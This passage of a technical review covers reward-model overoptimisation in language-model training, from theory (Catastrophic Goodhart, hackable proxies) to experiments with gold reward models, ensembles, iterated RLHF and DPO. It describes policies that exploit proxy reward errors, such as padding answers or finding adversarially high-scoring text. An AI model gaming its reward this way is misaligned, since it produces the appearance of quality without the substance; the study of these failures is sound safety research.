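| 200 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 300 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| 400 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 600 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Between 100 and 200 words, the proxy is never wrong by more than 0.25 and ranks every pair of answers correctly. It is also right to rank 300 words above 200, but after that, each further increase in the proxy lowers the true reward. This example contains no noise. The error is a fixed function of the response, and it is largest for the responses that optimising the proxy favours.

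### Rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty would help with the padded answers if the reference policy rarely wrote 600 words. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail completely against another kind of error. Their result concerns heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Extreme values are then rare, but not extremely rare, as with financial returns.

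The theorem assumes that the proxy reward has a finite mean and a heavy tail under the reference policy. Then for any target average reward, however high, and any divergence limit, however small, some policy meets both. Such a policy can be constructed by raising the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, and scaling down the probability of the rest. Since these responses all score more than t, they add at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their total probability rose, and it goes to zero as t grows.

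Suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x² (for x of at least 1), and take c = 5. With a threshold of t = 1,000, the new policy writes responses above the threshold 0.5% of the time, compared with once in a million for the reference policy. Those responses score 2,000 on average, so the policy's average reward rises by about 10, at a divergence of only 0.04 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is again about 10 and the divergence is 0.00007 nats. If scores instead had a lighter tail, exceeding x with probability e^(−x), the same construction would give a gain of about 5 at a divergence of about 5 nats, and raising the threshold would not reduce the divergence.

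If the true reward is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, a policy with almost zero divergence from the reference must have almost the same average true reward as the reference. Its proxy reward can still be arbitrarily high while its true reward is no better than before training, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Increasing the penalty coefficient β doesn't prevent this, because β multiplies a divergence close to zero.

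The proof holds even if the error is not independent of the true reward, but it assumes that the score depends only on the finished text, which is normal for single responses, and that the reward is effectively unbounded. It therefore doesn't cover pass/fail checkers, whose scores are bounded. Clipping the reward also prevents the problem.

More importantly, the theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that many other kinds of policy also get high reward, and that which one training reaches depends on the training dynamics. Training also can't reinforce a response until it has sampled it. At t = 1,000 in the example, sampling the response takes about a million draws from the reference policy.

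The effect of strong selection on the true reward depends on the error's tail and on whether the error is independent of the true reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are independent and have a much heavier tail than the true reward, selecting ever higher proxy scores brings the average true reward back to its starting level. Mild selection may have raised the average first, so independent noise can undo a gain, but it can't make the policy worse than the reference.

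Optimising a proxy can lower the true reward when the proxy's error depends on the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the true reward has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors occur mainly where the true reward is small. Selecting hard on the proxy drives the true reward to 0. In this construction the decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer.

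Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without bound if the error is independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they give an example where it fails. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact when the true reward is outside the range −1 to 1, but within that range it has an error with mean zero and variance 4. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of true reward, yet the very highest proxy scores go almost entirely to responses within the range that have large positive errors. They give 0 as the limit of the average true reward. With normal errors the limit is actually 1, because strong selection favours responses near the top of the range, but the true reward stops rising in either case.

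Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Because random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in reward, whereas catastrophic Goodhart requires large reward gains for little divergence.

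Two models and one search method are not much evidence, especially as there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of that length. If reward models do have light tails and their errors are independent, the true reward shouldn't fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall in their experiments with gold rewards. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because responses that trigger large errors also tend to have features people dislike. They don't rule out that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavier tails than the public ones.

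### How much improvement a given amount of preference data can support

The results so far take the proxy's error as given. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias study how the number of comparisons used to train a proxy limits what optimisation can achieve.

Their model reduces training to a selection problem. There is a large universe of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, so a larger p means that comparisons are useful across more prompts. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, which someone has chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt to come. The reference policy picks an admissible response without regard to reward, and so earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons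 in any way, provided its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Its gain over μ can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K uses a standard inequality. For any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q, the average of f under P is at most the KL divergence of P from Q plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q. Let P come from the trained policy and Q from the reference policy, and let f be t times the reward's excess over μ, for some positive t. The reward under the reference policy is normal, so the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

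gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and setting t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest limit, σ√(2K). The argument doesn't use the comparisons, so even a policy optimised on the exact true reward couldn't exceed this limit.

M limits the achievable reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about any others, whose expected reward therefore remains μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible for a given prompt, and the policy can at best pick the best of those. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A similar calculation that allows for the random number of admissible responses gives the same bound with N replaced by 1 + 2pM.

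If p = 0.001, the ceiling is 2.87σ with 30,000 comparisons, 3.58σ with 300,000, and 4.17σ with 3 million. Each tenfold increase in annotation raises the ceiling by less than the one before.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable dataset allows a gain close to the upper bound. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals the complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy then draws about exp(K) of the admissible ranked responses and returns the best, which is in effect best-of-n. The ranking covers only √(2M) responses, whereas the upper bound allowed for 2M, but this number enters through a logarithm, which the square root only halves. When K and the effective amount of data are large, the achievable gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. The same rate holds with noisy annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula, although the constant for finite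 datasets then depends on the noise.

They advise letting K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and they warn that a larger one risks over-optimising against the proxy. Nobody knows p in practice, so the rule can't give a first value for K, but it does show how to adjust one. If a developer has found a good budget for one dataset and then collects ten times as many comparisons, the budget should grow by about log 10, or 2.3 nats.

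The bound explains why the true reward would stop rising, but not why it would fall. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy reward for each response is its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Any policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected true reward, so a larger K can't reduce the expected true reward of the policy that maximises the proxy. The model therefore predicts saturation. The warning about over-optimisation also assumes that a real reward model is a less accurate estimate than this ideal proxy and makes systematic errors on high-scoring responses.

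To test the predicted dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter language model, with 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labelled pairs. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n and by exponential tilting, on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation.

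They fitted a constant plus a multiple of some function of M to ten such peaks per setting. R² is the share of the variation in the peaks that a fit accounts for. In the noisy settings, random labelling had reversed about a third of the preferences.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
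| 0.6B | exact | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth in proportion to M or √M clearly doesn't fit the data. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. With the smallest proxy the two forms are statistically indistinguishable, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. With exact labels and larger proxies, √(log M) has a small but statistically significant advantage. The two forms are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range √(log M) is almost linear in log M. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it can't separate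 the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts.

Each fit uses only the peak, so it contains no information about how the gold reward behaves beyond it. Neither best-of-n nor tilting trained a policy. Both redistributed probability among 8,192 responses that the reference model had already written, which limits the divergence to about 9 nats. Reinforcement learning can make a response common even if it would never have appeared in such a sample.

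### Proxies that are safe under any optimisation

If a proxy were unhackable, the question of how far to optimise it would not arise, but the previous section called such proxies unrealistic. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies where one has the higher expected proxy reward and the other has the higher expected true reward. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and increasing the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

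Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which have a higher true reward. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if each policy always cleans the same rooms. Two such policies with different proxy scores differ by at least 1 point, and the kitchen is worth only 1 point, so leaving it out can't reverse their order.

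But this safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The first policy has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all random policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action, and a random policy can adjust those frequencies by arbitrarily small amounts. If the two rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, some adjustment raises one and lowers the other.

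The result is relevant to language models because they choose tokens at random. It is less alarming than it sounds, though, because the definition counts any pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would visit, and ignores the size of the loss. Skalse and colleagues therefore call the definition conservative, and they leave open whether a hackable proxy can be safe under limited optimisation. They also show that useful unhackable pairs of reward functions exist for any finite set of policies.

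### The geometry of a rise and fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same linearity to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. The paper represents a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far it lies in that direction. Two rewards rank all policies identically if the angle between them, measured within the space of possible policies, is zero.

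The three-response example from the previous section illustrates this if B's true value is changed to 0.5. The proxy rewards for A, B and C are still 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the true values are now 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. There is only one situation, so the frequencies are the three probabilities, and the possible policies form a triangle. The angle between proxy and true reward is about 77 degrees. Steepest ascent on the proxy moves probability from B to both A and C. Since the angle is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises, from 0.694 to 0.743. B's probability is then zero, so the policy is on an edge of the triangle and can only shift probability between A and C. C has a slightly higher proxy reward than A, so the policy moves towards C, and the true reward falls to 0.4.

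Neither reward function changed here. The edge blocked the directions that would have increased both rewards. In larger problems the policy may reach many boundary faces like this edge, one after another, and the true reward can begin to fall at any of them.

With B's original true value of 0.6, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so steepest ascent would leave the true reward unchanged until it reached the edge. Under exponential tilting, the true reward in that example rose before it fell. Tilting changes probabilities in proportion to their current size, so C, which started at 2 per cent, grew slowly at first. The angle doesn't reflect how rare a response is under the reference policy, so we can't determine the outcome from it without also knowing the path that training takes.

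To see how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues optimised random proxies in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. Each proxy was a mixture of the true reward and another random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards and environments, and is not an estimate of how often this happens in language models.

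They also derive a method of early stopping that provably avoids the fall. A limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward can provide such a guarantee. Suppose a developer knows that this angle is at most θ degrees. Any step less than 90 − θ degrees from the proxy's direction is then less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, so it must raise the true reward. In the modified example, θ is about 77, so steps within about 13 degrees of the proxy are safe. The first stretch follows the proxy exactly, so it is safe. The move along the edge is at 83 degrees to the proxy, so the developer would stop when the policy reaches the edge, which is where the true reward peaks. In other cases, this rule gives up some improvement, because a step outside the limit may still raise the true reward.

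The angle θ makes this guarantee hard to apply to a language model. Karwowski and colleagues assume a finite list of states and actions small enough to work with directly, but the number of possible texts is far too large for that. They also assume that training follows steepest ascent through the space of frequencies, whereas gradient training changes network weights, each of which affects many frequencies at once. Calculating θ also requires the true reward. Without it, a developer has to assume a value for θ, and if that value is too small, the guarantee no longer applies.

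## Experiments that optimise a learned reward model and score the result with a stronger one

As a policy optimises its proxy, the true reward can in theory keep rising, level off, or peak and then fall. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured what happens with language models, using the gold-reward design described in the first section. Their GPT-3 series models are now several generations old, but most later experiments copy their method.

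The prompts were general instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of them and kept the rest as a test set. The response with the higher gold score was always labelled the better one, so the labels contained no noise. The policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, had already been trained to imitate human-written answers. Gao and colleagues optimised it against each proxy by best-of-n sampling and, separately, by PPO with no KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

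With both methods, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d = √KL. Two short formulas fit the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data separately for each method, and this β is not the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward to regressional Goodhart, and most of β to extremal Goodhart, both described in the previous section.

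They found the formulas by trial and error. The best evidence for them is that the best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of training, where it gives an infinite slope. Neither formula describes the proxy reward well.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

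d = α / (2β), with R = α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with R = βd

Take α = 1 and β = 0.3 as illustrative values. The best-of-n peak is then at d ≈ 1.67, or 2.8 nats. The reinforcement learning peak is at d = exp(2.33) ≈ 10.3, or about 106 nats, where the gold reward is 0.3 × 10.3 ≈ 3.1. Small changes in β move the second peak a long way:

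| β (with α = 1) | Best-of-n peak (nats) | Gold reward there | Reinforcement learning peak (nats) | Gold reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 41 | 2.2 |
| 0.30 | 2.8 | 0.83 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 403 | 5.0 |

The two methods have different fitted constants in practice, so the table is useful for comparing rows, not methods. Lowering β by a sixth, from 0.30 to 0.25, almost quadruples the divergence at which reinforcement learning should stop. A developer who estimated β from a few early measurements could easily set the divergence budget several times too high or too low.

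Fortunately, the curve is fairly flat around its peak. If x is the policy's distance d divided by the distance at the peak, the reinforcement learning formula simplifies to

share of the peak gain = x(1 − log x)

whatever the values of α and β. Stopping at half the best KL divergence (x ≈ 0.71) keeps 95 per cent of the gain, and stopping at a quarter of it keeps 85 per cent. Going to twice the best divergence keeps 92 per cent, but going to four times keeps only 61 per cent, and at about 7.4 times the policy is back to its starting quality. So if the formula holds and nobody knows exactly where the peak is, stopping too early is the cheaper mistake.

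### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave predictably better results. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use one value of α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. By the formula above, a larger proxy therefore gives a later and higher peak. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. These trends let the experimenters predict the highest gold reward that a proxy of a given size would allow.

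With a 12-million-parameter proxy, more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced the later decline, although the constants followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher reward. These results agree in direction with the theorem of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias in the previous section, in which the amount of preference data limits the achievable gain.

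Weak evidence also suggested that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through model size or through data. If so, developers could use held-out loss to choose between proxies of the same kind, but not to determine how far they can safely optimise against the one they choose.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither policy was close in ability to a current model.

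When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold reward at a given divergence from the starting policy stayed the same, even with no penalty at all. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping earlier. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, so the score developers monitor during training improved with no measurable gain in quality.

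On this account, a KL penalty can still prevent a lot of damage, because a run that settles near the peak ends up better than one that goes past it. This is consistent with the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues described earlier, in which a KL penalty turned a large loss of gold reward into a small gain. But the penalty doesn't enlarge the reliable region, and its strength must be right. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

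### Why divergence cannot compare optimisers

Best-of-n sampling with 60,000 draws moves a policy only 10 nats from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, its score from the stronger reward model peaked and began to fall at a much smaller divergence than PPO's did. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows like log n. Each PPO step builds on the changes made by earlier steps, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO therefore diverges far more for the same amount of improvement and the same amount of harm, so peaking at a larger divergence doesn't make it safer.

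Divergence measures every change in the policy, whether or not it affects reward. If a policy used to choose evenly among 1,000 equally good opening sentences and now always uses the same one, it has moved log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, but its answers are no better or worse. A policy that stops giving a disastrous answer it used to give 1 per cent of the time has moved only 0.01 nats. Two optimisers can differ greatly in how much of each kind of change they make.

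The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward rather than divergence. PPO at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward then reaches a higher peak. Developers who have tested a divergence budget with best-of-n, which takes much less compute to run, therefore can't simply use the same budget for reinforcement learning.

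### Replications, and the limits of a gold model

Several groups have reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, saw it in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it using PPO, a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, saw it in Alpaca-7B, using a gold model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

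The general pattern is therefore well established, but only for policies that are small or old by 2026 standards. More recent work covers parts of it. For instance, the 2026 experiments by Aouad and colleagues used a much larger gold model but did not train a policy. The evidence for the policy-size result and for the equivalence between a KL penalty and early stopping still comes mainly from the GPT-3 experiments.

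All of these studies share a limitation that newer models would not remove. The gold judge is also a network trained on preferences, and if it shares an error with the proxy, a policy that exploits the error appears to improve. Shared errors would make the gold reward peak later than the true reward, so a divergence budget based on a gold model is probably too large. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people intend.

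The gold model's scores are also less trustworthy after a long run. A policy that has moved 100 nats may write text unlike anything in the gold model's training data, so some of the measured decline could be the gold model's error. The two scores alone are not enough to tell whether it is.

Finally, a gold model is far more consistent than a group of annotators. Coste and colleagues tried to make the set-up more realistic by reversing a quarter of the labels at random. But human disagreement isn't purely random, and a systematic preference for, say, longer answers would affect training differently than random reversals would.

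### Ensembles of reward models

Training several proxies and distrusting any response on which they disagree can enlarge the reliable region. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying the order of the examples and the random starting values of the output layer. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

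Suppose one response gets scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 from five models, and another gets 2.8 from all five. The first response has the higher mean, 3 to 2.8, because one model overrates it. Taking the minimum instead ranks the second response higher, by 2.8 to 2. The third rule also ranks the second response higher, because with λ = 0.5 the variance of 4 reduces the first response's score from 3 to 1, while the second's stays at 2.8.

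With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 draws (8.4 nats), the minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was about 30 per cent higher with ensembles than with single reward models when the labels were exact, and about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Over 3,000 steps, both conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty of 0.2, twenty times as strong, which significantly reduced performance. The benefit of the combination therefore does not seem to come from the penalty alone. Using four reward models gave most of the benefit, and adding a fifth helped little.

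The computing resources needed to run several reward models during training are a practical obstacle. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reduces them by putting three output layers on one shared network, which reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models.

The more fundamental problem is that taking the minimum score protects only against errors that at least one member avoids. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because sometimes every member made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. This makes sense because models with the same pretraining are more likely to make the same errors, but separate pretraining is extremely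 expensive.

Dai and colleagues later included four-member ensembles, with both conservative rules, among the methods they tested. They report that these remained vulnerable, so the near-elimination of overoptimisation in the 2023 experiments doesn't seem to hold generally. (The same concern applies to using disagreement as a warning sign, which a later section discusses.)

### Keeping the policy near the reward model's data

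A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but the reward model's training data may lie mostly elsewhere. Dai and colleagues instead based a training method on the coverage definition of the reliable region, trying to keep the policy within that data.

Dai and colleagues' reward model has two outputs. One is the usual score, and the other predicts the next token in the responses the reward model was trained on. They call a token unsupported if the second output gives it a probability of zero in its context, though in practice the method depends on a cutoff because a network rarely gives exactly zero. During PPO, the value model learns to assign the lowest possible value to any continuation that begins with an unsupported token, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values, whereas an ensemble's penalty also changes the scores of familiar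 responses.

Dai and colleagues checked whether support matters by collecting responses from throughout training and pairing each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of the pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its test set. On unsupported responses, agreement dropped to 58.1 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Unsupported responses also became more common as ordinary training went on. These results are direct evidence for the distribution-shift argument in the second section.

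In the main experiment, with proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, proxy reward rose under every method, but under most of them, including the KL penalty, gold reward later fell. With the support rule, gold reward kept rising, even at divergences where it had already begun to fall in KL-penalised runs. Distance from the reference policy was evidently a poor guide to where these proxies could be trusted.

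Another method, constrained PPO, held the proxy reward below a threshold chosen from earlier experiments. The proxy reward stayed near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. So a safe level of proxy reward doesn't guarantee a safe policy, because many policies of different quality have the same proxy reward.

Favouring supported responses doesn't help when the proxy overrates familiar ones, such as C in the three-response example. Dai and colleagues say they assume a well-trained reward model. They also point out that a prompt unlike any in the reward data may have no supported response.

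### Refreshing the reward model during training

Developers can also move the reliable region along with the policy, by collecting new comparisons of its current responses and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Multiplying by k gives

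R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward, compared with a single run of the same length. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10.3, four rounds raise the gold reward by about 4.3 (0.3 × 10.3 × 1.39), from 3.1 to 7.4.

Taken literally, the formula implausibly predicts that gains can grow without limit, because k rounds that each stop at their own peak give k times the gain of one round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when rounds become very short, and they listed the two assumptions as things to test.

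Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this procedure. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxies had 70 or 160 million, and their gold model was the 7-billion-parameter model that Coste and colleagues used. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and PPO then ran for 6,000 steps against a newly trained proxy. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

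In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still had positive gold rewards at divergences that large. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank with each round, but the improvement mostly levelled off after the third, and some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

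The best results came from training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far, which by the fourth round meant four times as much data as in the first. The improvement could have come from fresh data, more data, or both. Two other configurations partly separate these effects by keeping the amount of data constant. One trained only on the latest comparisons, and the other sampled from all rounds. Both also clearly improved on the first round, so fresh comparisons help even when the total doesn't grow.

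The average scores made the later proxies look slightly better than they were. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. At high divergence, the two distributions moved apart again in every round, fastest in the first. A proxy's scores can match the gold model's on average and still be inaccurate for the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most.

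The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice, although it discards the previous round's training. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to a loss of entropy during the long training. Starting from a blend of the latest policy's weights and its starting weights gave steady improvement on average, but did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

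The experiment shows that a new reward model doesn't repair a damaged policy, so a developer who plans to refresh the proxy still has to stop each round in time. It doesn't directly test βd log k, because the formula assumes that each round continues from the last policy and covers only a short distance. The version that continued from the last policy did worst, but the rounds were long enough to go past the peak. Restarting from the original model breaks the assumption that distances add up. The flattening after three rounds is also ambiguous, because log k itself grows more slowly with each round.

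At the smaller size, ensembles of proxies from successive rounds had no clear advantage over the latest proxy alone. At 160 million parameters, the ensembles improved substantially, and by the fourth round they performed nearly as well as the configuration that trained on all the data.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some popular methods skip the reward model altogether. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on pairs of responses. It starts from the exp(r / β) reweighting that the first section gave as the ideal result of KL-penalised training, with β again the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

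r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore fit the preferences by changing only the policy, and the formula above defines an implicit reward. Training does not sample from the policy or repeatedly query a proxy, so one might expect overoptimisation to disappear.

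*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that more optimisation did not always improve a model's summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. Instead of a gold reward model, they used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset. As the penalty weakened and the policies moved further from their starting point, this win rate rose and then fell.

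With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. Repeated exposure to the same examples can't explain this decline, because the models had not yet trained on any example twice.

A likelier cause is that the training objective constrains the model too little, because it depends only on the two responses in each pair. Suppose training makes the preferred response half as likely as before and the rejected one twenty times less likely. The ratio between them has grown tenfold in favour of the preferred response, so the objective improves. But the probability that both responses lost has to go to other responses, and the data doesn't determine which. Rafailov and colleagues observed that preferred responses became less likely during training. This wasn't harmful in itself, since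 win rates rose at first while it was happening, but win rates fell as the decline continued.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. These data confirm that the curve rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula describes it.

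Policy size had a clearer effect here than in the 2022 GPT-3 experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest was much less prone to it and, under IPO, hardly declined. The two findings may be compatible, because in direct methods the policy also serves as the implicit reward model. A larger policy therefore means a larger reward model, and larger reward models helped in the GPT-3 experiments.

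Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs barely predicted win rate. Penalising length changed the relationship between divergence and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as divergence increased, so padding was not the only weakness.

### Can training be too pessimistic?

Most of these remedies make the policy more cautious about what the proxy rewards, which can lower the gold reward it reaches. In their 2026 work on robust regret, Wang and colleagues compared the highest gold reward reached by several methods. PPO reached 1.20 and GRPO 1.27, but standard worst-case training, which maximises reward under the most damaging plausible error in the proxy, reached only 0.79.

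Suppose the errors in the scores for a single prompt can add up to at most δ. The most damaging error subtracts all of δ from the score of the response that the policy writes most often. The policy can limit this damage only by spreading its probability over more responses, including ones with low scores.

Wang and colleagues instead minimise worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best policy under the same erroneous scores. The most damaging error then adds δ to a response that already scores well but that the policy rarely produces. The method protects against this error by keeping some probability on several high-scoring responses, so it uses the proxy's ranking. The method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43.

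Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the more worrying claim, in *Pessimism's Paradox*, that caution early in training makes later exploitation worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three penalty strengths, where a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its reference. They then trained each version further by reinforcement learning against three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Their damage score adds up the amounts by which the rescaled proxy reward exceeded the rescaled accuracy during training. It was 31.1 for the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest.

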